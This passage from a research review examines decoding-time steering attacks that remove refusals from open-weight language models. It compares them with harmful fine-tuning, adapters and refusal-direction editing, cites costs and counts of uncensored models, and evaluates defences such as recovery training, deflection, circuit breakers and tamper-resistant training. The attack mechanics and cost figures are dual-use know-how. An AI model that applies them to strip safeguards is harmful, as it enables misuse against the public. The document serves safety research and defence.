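For the recovered reward, the table shows Qian and colleagues' keyword-matching success rates on HarmBench requests and the average severity their GPT judge assigned, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column estimates the average severity of the successes alone, assuming the judge rated every response and gave refusals a 1.

| Aligned model | Success rate | Average severity | Estimated severity of successes |
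|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 3.22 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.0% | 2.63 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 81.5% | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5% | 2.13 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.5% | 1.53 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.5% | 1.34 | 1.9 |

Gemma 7B had nearly the same success rate as Llama 3.1 8B, but its responses were much milder. If the judge had given only 1s and 5s, Qwen2.5 14B's average of 1.53 would mean that 13% of its responses were seriously harmful, and Gemma 2 27B's average of 1.34 would mean 8.5%. The success rates for these two models would then be more than four times too high. The judge applied Meta's safety policy, so even a 5 means only that a response seriously breaks that policy, not that its content is correct.

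Some of the successes may have been barely readable. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and it is low for ordinary fluent text. For successful AdvBench responses from Llama 3.1 8B, Qian and colleagues report an average perplexity of 19 with the recovered reward, 333 with a base-model helper and 838 with a fine-tuned helper. A few broken responses can inflate such an average, but these figures suggest that keyword matching counted a fair amount of gibberish as successful. Steering with a helper model does not always produce such text, since the fine-tuned helper's average on Llama 3.1 70B was only 25.

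The results for gpt-oss-120b are more reliable. Lu and colleagues scored them with HarmBench's classifier, which agreed closely with human judgments in Souly and colleagues' comparison. However, the classifier also can't establish that the instructions would work.

### When stronger guidance makes answers worse

Zhou and colleagues found that the rate of harmful answers from reversed models rose and then fell as guidance strengthened, with both of their classifiers. The most safety-trained of the models they built themselves generally needed weaker guidance than the others.

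The reversal formula shows how such a decline can happen. Suppose the base model gives a sensible next word a probability of 0.5 and a meaningless symbol a probability of 0.0001, while the aligned model gives the word 0.05 and the symbol one in a billion. The word is 10 times as likely under the base model as under the aligned model, but the symbol is 100,000 times as likely, so the reversed reward is higher for the symbol. At a guidance strength of 0.5, the word is still 50 times as likely as the symbol. At a guidance strength of 1, the symbol is twice as likely as the word.

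This is over-optimisation, where more guidance still raises the reward but makes the text worse. Qian and colleagues found that stronger guidance made the text less fluent. On AdvBench requests to Qwen2.5 14B, going from the weakest guidance they tested to the strongest raised perplexity from 7.5 to 32.6. It also raised the average harm score, assigned by a separate reward model, from 0.32 to 1.89. With Llama 3.1 8B, the last increase in guidance added only 0.15 to the harm score but raised perplexity by more than the two previous increases combined. The harm score never fell in the range they tested, so its peak may lie at stronger guidance.

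Best-of-N has the same weakness. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) relates it to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is likely to have overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the reward model is likely to have overrated the answer with the highest score. If each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the top answer's lead over a typical answer is error. The top answer's true quality still rises with N, but more slowly than its score.

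An imperfect reward doesn't have to make answers worse as selection gets stronger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case, in which a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks them all correctly. Quality falls only if the errors are worst in the answers that strong selection favours, such as odd texts unlike anything in the reward model's training data. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists four possible outcomes as selection gets stronger. Quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that quality rose and then fell as N grew in ordinary best-of-N, but kept improving when its method subtracted a penalty for answers that were unusual for the reward model.

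In an attack, the reward usually measures distance from a refusal, while the attacker wants a useful answer. Stronger guidance helps at first, since a model has to stop refusing before it can help, but it can make the answers less useful once the refusals are gone. Keyword matching can't detect this decline, so a researcher who uses it to choose the guidance strength could set it well above the level that produces the most useful answers.

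Over-optimisation gives developers little protection, because a user who gets nonsense can reduce the guidance strength. It is more of an obstacle to misuse when the answer is fluent but wrong and the user lacks the expertise to notice.

### The jailbreak tax

Since hazardous requests have no convenient answer key, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers instead. For example, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B until it refused 95.5% of the primary-school word problems in a collection called GSM8K. Then they applied eight attacks and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

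$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answers. If a model got 90% right before the jailbreak and gets 45% of its answers right after it, the tax is 50%.

The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92% across the attacks and was not clearly related to their success rates. The largest loss came from an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt. Retraining the model, or showing it many examples of compliance, reduced accuracy only slightly. Attacks can therefore bypass refusals without damaging a model's abilities, although many do damage them.

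None of the eight attacks altered decoding. Lu and colleagues applied the same test to steering, with Nikolić and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama model as the target. Their hybrid formula had a tax of zero on GSM8K. However, the steered large model solved 88% of the 300 problems, and the small helper model that steered it solved 85% by itself. That difference of about nine answers could be chance, so the result doesn't show that the large model contributed anything.

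Competition problems are a better test because the helper is worse at them. The table shows the share of problems that each model solved, counting unanswered ones as failures. It gives two taxes for the hybrid formula, one based on Lu and colleagues' own measurement of the original model and the other on the accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured earlier.

| Problems | Helper alone | Steered model | Original model, Lu | Original model, Nikolić | Tax, Lu baseline | Tax, Nikolić baseline |
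|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school word problems | 85% | 88% | about 89% | 94% | 0% | 5% |
| Competition, easiest level | 61% | 79% | 70% | 90% | −16% | 10% |
| Competition, middle level | 37% | 55% | 52% | 77% | −15% | 22% |
| Competition, hardest level | 10% | 19% | 22% | 45% | −8% | 47% |

At the easiest and middle competition levels, the steered model scored 18 points higher than the helper, so the large model contributed abilities of its own.

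The negative taxes would mean that steering improved the model's mathematics. Lu and colleagues attribute them to a selection effect. The steered model leaves hard problems unanswered more often than easy ones, so the problems that count towards the tax are easier than average. This can't be the whole explanation, because at the easiest competition level the steered model solved 79% of the problems, with unanswered ones counted as failures, while the original model solved 70%.

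Lu and colleagues' baseline also looks low, since Nikolić and colleagues measured much higher accuracy for the same original model. Using Nikolić and colleagues' baseline, the tax is positive at every level and reaches 47% on the hardest problems. That figure is rough, because the two groups may have used different prompts or limits on answer length. A tight limit would have lowered the scores of both the original and the steered model in Lu and colleagues' tests, making the last column too high. A small tax is credible on easy problems, but we can't tell from these data how much steering reduces accuracy on hard ones.

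### From mathematics to dangerous expertise

More capable models may lose less of their ability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 prompt-based jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. The average jailbreak tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning effort. Nikolić and colleagues had not found a smaller tax in larger Llama models. Many of the jailbreaks in the newer study hide the question in a cipher, which stronger models decode more reliably. Steering leaves the question in plain words, so this part of the improvement may not apply to steered models.

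Jailbreaks reduce performance more on tasks that need long reasoning. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, they reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the question set that demanded the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that demanded the least. In a preliminary experiment where the model acted as an agent, the average loss was 40%. Steering that alters every token could have a similar effect, because one wrong step can ruin a long procedure. If steering caused an error in 1% of steps, a 50-step procedure would be free of errors only 61% of the time.

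Results in mathematics probably overstate how well steering would work in hazardous fields. A small helper model has learned plenty of school mathematics but may have learned little about weapons. A user can also check many mathematical answers and retry the wrong ones, while a novice can't easily tell a sound laboratory protocol from a flawed one.

Two studies from February 2026 measured how much language models help novices with biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from mid-2025 with the safety classifiers turned off. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without.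 A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

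Refusals don't seem to have been the main obstacle in either study. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the laboratory study, the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, which removing refusals would not have corrected. Both studies used models from 2025, none of them steered. In Raschka's comparison, the best open-weight models of December 2026 were only about three months behind closed ones, so they are well ahead of the models in these studies and might help a novice more.

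## Why steer a model when its weights can be changed?

Anyone who can steer an open-weight model can also retrain or edit it. The added risk from decoding-time attacks therefore depends on what they offer beyond those older methods.

### Three ways to change the weights

Harmful fine-tuning continues a model's training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 100 examples nearly eliminated a model's refusals. Even training on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI.

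Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and takes far more memory than running the model. A low-rank adapter is a cheaper version, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a matrix of weights $W$, the correction is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The adapter is a small separate file, which the user can attach, detach or merge into the model.

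In the remaining method, someone identifies a refusal direction in the model's internal activations and edits the weights so that the model can barely produce that pattern. This involves no training on harmful answers.

### Modified models are already public

Many people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already modified. The most detailed recent count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face by the AI security company 10a Labs. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and lists 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers.

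About 89 new originals appeared each month until the end of October 2025. Then a developer released a tool that removes refusal directions with a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The tool accounted for just over half of the new models, so output from other methods, or from makers who didn't name their tool, must have grown as well.

One account that had published 936 compressed copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that other copies of its models are still circulating.

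These counts are approximate because a language model sorted the search results, nobody checked its accuracy against human labels, and the same weights can appear in several entries. The survey also leaves out models shared privately or on other sites. Not all modified models comply reliably. Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 of them in a 2025 study, summarised by 10a Labs, and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

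Most of the activity involves small models. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters alone make up 41% of the entries, and they run on a laptop or a home graphics card. They are much less capable than the largest open-weight models, which leaves a possible role for steering. Small modified models also make steering easier, since a user who finds one from the right family doesn't need to train a helper.

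### What each method costs

Published costs for changing the weights are low, and several come from research with other aims. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 2,500 harmful examples because its defence needed a bad model for comparison. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), a project on finding jailbreaks automatically, trained adapters that weakened the refusals of two larger models. It spent more on generating the example answers than on the training.

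The largest model with a published price is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. The online explainer *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that researchers fine-tuned it in an April 2026 safety evaluation, and its refusals on standard tests fell from 100% to 5%.

| Method | Aligned model | One-off cost | Extra computation per answer |
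|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 62 seconds on four graphics processors | None |
| Low-rank adapter | Gemma 4 31B | About $25 | None once merged |
| Low-rank adapter | Llama 2 70B Chat | Under $200 | None once merged |
| Low-rank adapter | gpt-oss-120b | About $9 | None once merged |
| Fine-tuning | Kimi K2.5 | Under $500 and about 10 hours' work | None |
| Steering with two 7B helpers | Llama 2 13B Chat | Fine-tuning one helper | 108% |
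| Steering with two 7B helpers | Llama 2 70B Chat | Fine-tuning one helper | 20% |
| Steering with a recovered reward | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 minutes on one graphics processor | 125% |
| Steering with a recovered reward | Llama 3.1 70B | None if the reward already exists | About 14% |

The Llama 2 adapter is from an older experiment that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites. The 20% figure is Zhao and colleagues' own estimate. Each helper has a tenth of the large model's parameters, so running two adds about a fifth to the computation. By the same arithmetic, steering a 13-billion-parameter model with the same pair more than doubles the computation. Shrinking the helpers to 1.3 billion parameters reduces the added computation for the 70-billion-parameter model to 3.7%, but makes the steering noticeably less effective.

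Qian and colleagues put the total computation for steering an 8-billion-parameter model at 2.25 times that of ordinary decoding. Their small reward model does the same amount of scoring whatever the size of the target model, so steering adds proportionally less computation as the target grows. The 14% in the table is based on the assumption that computation is proportional to the number of parameters.

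Steering can require training, although it is sometimes described as training-free. Zhao and colleagues list about 100 training steps for harmful fine-tuning and none for their own method, but that count omits the steps that produced their unsafe helper. Qian and colleagues had to train an 8-billion-parameter model with an adapter to recover their reward. Someone interested in only one small model could have used that effort to remove its refusals directly.

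Qian and colleagues compared the time their steering method takes with that of a prompt attack. The attack needed 4.3 hours to find a single piece of text that works on many requests, but each request then took about two seconds less than with steering. Steering therefore takes less total time for fewer than about 7,400 requests. The paper does not make the same comparison with fine-tuning.

As a rough illustration, suppose a 70-billion-parameter model generates an answer for one cent, and two helpers add 0.2 cents per answer. An adapter that costs $200 then pays for itself after 100,000 answers, and one that costs $9 does so after 4,500, even if the helpers cost nothing to obtain. Steering is therefore cheaper for someone with a few dozen questions, and changing the weights is cheaper for someone who runs a service, though at these prices money is unlikely to decide the choice for either.

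### Access, reversibility and sharing

Steering with helper models requires full token probabilities, which anyone running the models has. It also requires the models to share a list of tokens, which can be harder to arrange, especially if a developer releases one very large model with no smaller models in the same family. Zhao and colleagues point to techniques for matching different token lists, and Qian and colleagues' reward avoids the problem because it takes text as input. Changing the weights requires only the model itself and, for fine-tuning, some examples. However, steering has an advantage with hosted models that provide access to token probabilities but not weights.

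Reversibility gives users little reason to choose steering over changing the weights. Steering ends when the user switches it off, but an adapter is just as easy to remove, and a user who has overwritten the original weights can usually download them again.

The methods differ most in how easily they can be shared. A modified model works in ordinary software, so one person can modify it and thousands can use the result. A steered model needs special decoding code and at least one extra model on every user's machine. Zhou and colleagues argue that their attack is still easy to distribute because it consists of a formula applied to models that people can already download.

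Convenience seems to affect how widely modified models are used. 10a Labs found 1,643 public applications that use or recommend such models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth picked up in mid-2025, months before the one-command tool appeared, as a popular program for installing models locally matured. If people adopt what is easy to install, steering is unlikely to spread widely until someone makes it as easy to install.

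### Which method gives better results?

Zhao and colleagues compared steering with harmful fine-tuning on three models of 13 billion parameters. On Llama 2, steering succeeded on 99.4% of AdvBench requests and fine-tuning on 93.7%. On Vicuna and Baichuan, steering's success rate was higher by at most 2.5 percentage points. A reward model rated the steered answers as more harmful on Llama 2 (3.85 against 3.73) and Baichuan (4.82 against 4.39), but slightly less harmful on Vicuna (4.31 against 4.38). On a second set of 100 requests, the success rates were almost equal, but the steered answers had clearly higher harm scores on all three models.

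The Llama 2 result may be due more to poor fine-tuning than to steering. The fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller fine-tuned helper did alone. Better examples or settings might have closed the gap. The success rates also depend on AdvBench's lenient scoring rule. And the comparison leaves out the 70-billion-parameter model, even though Zhao and colleagues argue for steering mainly because large models are hard to fine-tune.

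In Zhou and colleagues' more controlled comparison, steering mostly beat training on reversed preferences but lost by a wide margin on the most safety-trained models. The training used DPO with low-rank adapters, which may be a weak baseline. In *HarmRLVR* (2025), a study of harmful training methods, DPO reached a success rate of 42.4%, compared with 96.9% for reinforcement learning. The DPO models tended to repeat the harmful request instead of answering it. DPO may have worked better for Zhou and colleagues, who used different data. If it didn't, even a weak training method beat steering on the most safety-trained models.

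Changing the weights can also damage a model. In *HarmRLVR*, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama 3 8B's success rate on AdvBench from 0.6% to 89.2%. Its score for general usefulness hardly changed, but its accuracy on a separate test fell from 78.3% to 66.1%. Reinforcement learning avoided such losses. In the jailbreak-tax experiments, retraining also reduced accuracy only slightly, while it remained uncertain how much accuracy steering lost on hard problems. None of this suggests that steering gives more competent answers than a well-made modified model.

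### How much risk does steering add?

One view is that steering adds very little to what changing the weights already allows. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious. At present it takes little work. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards and that highly motivated malicious actors are the real concern. Unskilled users can download a model that someone else has modified, and motivated ones can make their own. It is hard to find someone who could set up a steered model but couldn't run a one-command editing tool.

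The case for taking steering seriously rests on situations where changing the weights is difficult, slow or blocked.

Zhao and colleagues give model size as the reason, and open-weight models have grown much larger since they wrote. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported the release of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, or eighteen graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Steering would still require those eighteen processors, because the large model has to run. Training an adapter would take more memory than that, and full fine-tuning would take far more still. The $500 spent on Kimi K2.5 suggests that an expert can fine-tune a model with a trillion parameters. Steering may save such a user some specialised engineering work, but it won't let someone with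 a single computer use the largest models.

Another possible advantage is that an attacker could try reusing a recovered reward, like Qian and colleagues', on a new model the day it is released, although theirs worked much less well on some models than on others. But modifying each new model separately can also be quick. 10a Labs describes one producer who released altered versions of models from 72 families in 79 days.

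The strongest argument for steering is that it could bypass safeguards that developers design only against fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes tamper resistance as resistance to "harmful forms of fine-tuning" and calls for worst-case tests that use malicious fine-tuning. A developer who followed this advice exactly could release a model that passes these tests and keeps refusing after fine-tuning, but stops refusing when a user steers it.

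That risk will stay small as long as fine-tuning remains easy. For the open-weight models available in 2026, the evidence suggests that steering adds little, since weight changes are cheap, last indefinitely and are easy to share. Steering would matter more if developers made weight changes hard.

It would help settle the question if researchers steered one large, recent model, trained an adapter for the same model, and compared the two methods on the same requests. They would score the answers for correctness as well as compliance, and count all the resources each method needs, including the helper's training and the hours of skilled work. If the adapter gave equally good answers for similar effort, the argument from size would fail. The same comparison on a model built to resist fine-tuning would be more revealing. If steering restored compliance after fine-tuning had failed, steering would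 be a threat in its own right.

Evidence about real use is also missing. 10a Labs' survey counts modified models, and steering leaves no modified file, so the survey can't show whether steering is rare. Searching public application code for software that combines several models' token probabilities would be a better way to find out.

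## Can training make refusals hold under steering?

Even if developers find a way to make a model's weights hard to change, its refusals will also have to withstand steering. Steering works only if harmful continuations keep some probability and the attacker has a reward, or a contrast between two models, that favours them. A trained defence has to remove at least one of these conditions. It is at a disadvantage because the decoder alters the logits after the model has produced them, so the trained weights can affect the outcome again only at the next token.

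### Going back to a refusal

Refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues write the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ as a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token of the answer and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. In the extreme case, training reduces the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model then never gives the harmful answer by itself, but anyone who forces the first token gets the rest of the answer.

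To reduce the second factor, Qi and colleagues built examples that start with a harmful request and the opening of a harmful answer, then break off into a refusal. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 of these examples, leaving out the harmful opening half of the time and otherwise giving it a random length between 1 and 100 tokens. They also mixed in harmless instructions with the model's own earlier answers to keep its everyday behaviour the same. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on their 330 harmful instructions.

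| Attack | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding optimised text to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Searching over sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little in general quality. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

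Later work has extended the effect deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of preference training with standard DPO over the first 128 tokens of 200 unsafe answers. In all three models tested, the staged version's total suppression of unsafe tokens was about three times that of standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with standard DPO.

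*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into a half-written answer, and reads the network's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless answers are much easier to tell apart there than at the answer's own tokens, and the difference grows as the answer gets longer. Evidently a model can continue a harmful answer even when its internal state clearly indicates that the answer is harmful. But the decoding software has to do this check, so a user who runs the model can leave it out.

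Training a model to return to a refusal after it starts a harmful answer can increase the number of samples an attacker needs. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and always finishes it. An attacker needs 693 samples for an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If recovery training adds a 5% chance of switching to a refusal at every later token, only 0.6% of harmful openings reach 100 tokens, and the attacker needs about 117,000 samples for an even chance of getting one that long.

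Guidance is much less affected. A scaled reward that favours continuing over refusing by 4 points reduces the chance of switching to a refusal from 5% to 0.1% per token. About 90% of openings then reach 100 tokens without switching, and the extra KL divergence over the whole answer is less than 5 nats. However, the attacker must steer throughout, because steering only the opening is no longer enough.

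Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Deflection*, make the same objection but give no calculation. They argue that if an attacker can alter the logits at every step, suppressing a late refusal is no harder than suppressing an early one. They repeated Qi and colleagues' training on Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it with an attack that forces an agreeable opening and then penalises words associated with refusing for the rest of the answer. The attack succeeded on 92.6% of AdvBench requests before the training and 59.4% after it, with a standard deviation of nearly 8 points between runs for the second figure. Recovery training helps here too, but far less than when the attacker interfered only at the start.

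### Making harmful answers less likely

Zhao and colleagues tried a more direct defence against their own steering method. Training usually adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss $-\log \pi(h \mid x)$, which makes the text $h$ more likely given the prompt $x$. Gradient ascent increases the loss instead, making $h$ less likely. Zhao and colleagues applied 100 steps of gradient ascent to Llama 2 13B Chat, using 200 harmful requests with answers. The model's accuracy on school mathematics fell by less than a percentage point.

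The paper's introduction reports that this defence reduced attack success by 20%. The results section reports reductions of 20 to 40 percentage points for the search over sampling settings, but only 5 to 10 for steering with helper models. Steering had succeeded on 99.4% of AdvBench requests to this model, so a drop of 5 to 10 points would leave roughly nine requests in ten answered.

The steering formula helps to explain the small effect. It multiplies the large model's token probabilities by the ratio between two small models' probabilities, and training the large model doesn't change that ratio. If training makes a harmful token ten times less likely relative to a refusal, an attacker who steers needs an extra 2.3 points of scaled reward to restore the old odds. An attacker who samples at random would need about ten times as many draws, which fits the larger reductions for that attack.

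Running gradient ascent for many steps is liable to damage the model's language in general. Each step lowers a token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the push approaches its full strength as the token becomes less likely and never fades by itself. Gradient ascent also doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Developers therefore have to stop early or add loss terms that preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

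### Answering a different question

Rachidy and colleagues propose a defence that targets the attacker's reward. They train a model to give a harmless answer on a related topic when something prevents it from refusing. For example, they turned a request for ideas on stealing from a museum into a question about how museums protect their collections.

The training data starts from 100 harmful instructions. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a harmless question, and combining the resulting pairs with 34 agreeable openings gave 3,400 training examples. Each example contains a harmful answer and a harmless one. Because both answers begin with the same agreeable opening, the model can't learn to tell them apart by the first few words, so training has to act on what comes later.

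The table gives success rates for the attack that forces an agreeable opening and penalises refusal words. A Gemini model judged whether each response contained harmful content.

| Aligned model | No added defence | Recovery training | Deflection training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.3% | Not tested | 8.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | Not tested | 13.1% |

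The models' accuracy on short tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed little. Without an attack, they still openly refused most harmful requests, although the share fell from 96% to 86% for Llama 3.2 3B.

The result depended heavily on the training method. When Rachidy and colleagues used DPO on the same examples, the attack still succeeded on 72.6% of requests to Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 8.5% for the method they chose. DPO rewards a gap between the probabilities of the two answers, and training can widen that gap by making the harmful answer less likely without making the harmless one likely. The chosen method also directly raises the probability of the harmless answer, which may be why it worked better.

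Deflection works against this attack because a penalty on refusal words affects harmless and harmful answers equally. A learned reward might score them differently. Suppose an attacker steers a large deflecting model with two small models, one that refuses and one that complies. The contrast between the small models is strongest at the start of the answer and fades afterwards, so the large model might well still deflect. But if the developer has also released a small deflecting model, the attacker can fine-tune a copy of it to comply. The contrast between that pair directly favours the harmful answer over the harmless one. An attacker could also train a separate reward model to recognise deflection.

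Neither Rachidy and colleagues' experiment nor Zhao and colleagues' test of gradient ascent used a separate reward model. Qian and colleagues tested their recovered reward against two safeguards in the decoding software, a filter for improbable text and a limit on the candidate tokens. The reward remained effective except under very tight limits.

Unlike refusal, deflection can mislead people whose requests are legitimate. If the model mistakes such a request for a harmful one, it may answer a different question without saying so. Deflection also rules out measuring attacks by keyword matching, which would count every successful deflection as a successful attack.

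*Training with Honeypots* (2026) assumes that some attacks will succeed and trains models to give less actionable answers when they do.

### Disrupting the internal computation

Other defences try to make the model unable to continue a harmful answer coherently. Circuit breakers do this through the network's activations. During training, the developer runs harmful text through both the model and a frozen copy of its original version, then penalises similarity between their activations:

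$$\sum_{\ell} \max\!\big(0,\; \cos(r_\ell,\, r_\ell^{0})\big)$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ in the model being trained, and $r_\ell^{0}$ is the corresponding vector in the original model. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Another term keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of the original model.

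Reward-guided decoding can only recover a harmful answer if the model has a sensible one among its possible outputs. Refusal training makes that answer less likely but leaves it there. If circuit breaking works as intended, the model's possible outputs to a harmful request would be mostly nonsense, so there would be no good answer for the reward to select. An attacker could still add helper models, but the harmful content would then have to come from them, and the large model would contribute little.

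*Training with Honeypots* gives a reason to doubt that training can make refusals hold under steering. A model can learn to move or disguise its harmful activations without making harmful text much less likely, and the defensive advantage may then disappear. Reward-guided decoding uses only the output probabilities, so a model changed in this way would be about as easy to steer as before.

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for interference with its activations. An optimiser looks for a small disturbance $\delta$ that would make the model comply, and training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model refuses anyway:

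$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L(\theta, \delta)$$

The loss $L$ is low when the model behaves safely, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. Steering disturbs activations only indirectly, through the tokens it selects, which become the network's input at the next step. A model trained this way might therefore return to refusing from a wider range of half-written answers. But decoding has no limit like $\varepsilon$, because an attacker can add any number to a logit.

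### What TamperBench tested

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect refusals when the user changes the model itself. TAR, one of the best-known methods, uses meta-learning to train the model against future fine-tuning attacks. The developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data and measures how harmful the copy becomes. The developer then changes the original weights so that the same attack would produce a less harmful copy, and repeats the process many times while trying to preserve the model's general ability.

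In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested TAR and several other defences against a common set of attacks. They used 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth alters its internal representations while it runs. The researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost at most 10% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

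Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1. The limit on lost accuracy makes this result more convincing because, without it, the search could select a version of Qwen3 8B that looked harmful but whose accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

The defended versions of Llama did little better than the undefended one, which had a worst-case score of 0.88. A successor to circuit breakers reduced this to 0.87. TAR reduced it to 0.76, but even before any attack the TAR model answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's usefulness.

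The published suite doesn't include changes to the logits, so it can't show how any of these models would behave under steering. A defence that fails against fine-tuning might hold against steering, because fine-tuning overwrites the weights that contain the defence, while steering leaves them in place. The opposite could also be true. The attack on internal representations is the most similar to steering because it also leaves the weights unchanged, and it had fairly mild effects on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But it acts before the network produces its logits, so it is a poor guide to the effects of steering, which changes the logits afterwards.

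The results matter indirectly for steering because attackers typically use models of this size as helpers. If fine-tuning can make a small model comply, attackers can use the difference between its original and fine-tuned versions to steer a larger model. The large model's resistance to steering therefore depends partly on the tamper resistance of smaller models in the same family, which developers may have protected less carefully.

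Qi and colleagues had more success against fine-tuning by strongly limiting how much it could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 4.6% of harmful instructions with this limit and 88.9% without it. But the limit is part of the fine-tuning procedure, so it suits companies that fine-tune models for customers on their own servers, while someone with a downloaded model would use the ordinary procedure.

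### Training for the attacker's decoder

Developers normally train refusals on the assumption that a user will sample one answer with ordinary decoding. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model for a decoding procedure that the developer knows in advance. In its safety example, worst-of-N, an attacker samples N answers and keeps the one with the lowest safety reward, whereas best-of-N keeps the one with the highest reward.

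For every training prompt, the model writes 100 answers before this training begins. The developer uses their rewards to convert the reward of any new answer into a rank $u$, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In the version that performed best, training replaces the reward with

$$R(u) = -e^{-10u}$$

The worst answer scores $-1$, one at the tenth percentile scores $-0.37$, and the median scores $-0.007$. Training therefore concentrates on the bad answers an attacker would keep, since making a good answer excellent barely raises its score.

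With N set to 4, this training raised the win rate by up to 5% over the best existing method. A larger model rated the answers, and the win rate compares the worst of four from the trained model with the worst of four from the model before this training. It measures relative harmlessness, so it doesn't show how often either model complied with harmful requests. Four draws is also a very mild attack compared with the hundreds or thousands a patient user could make.

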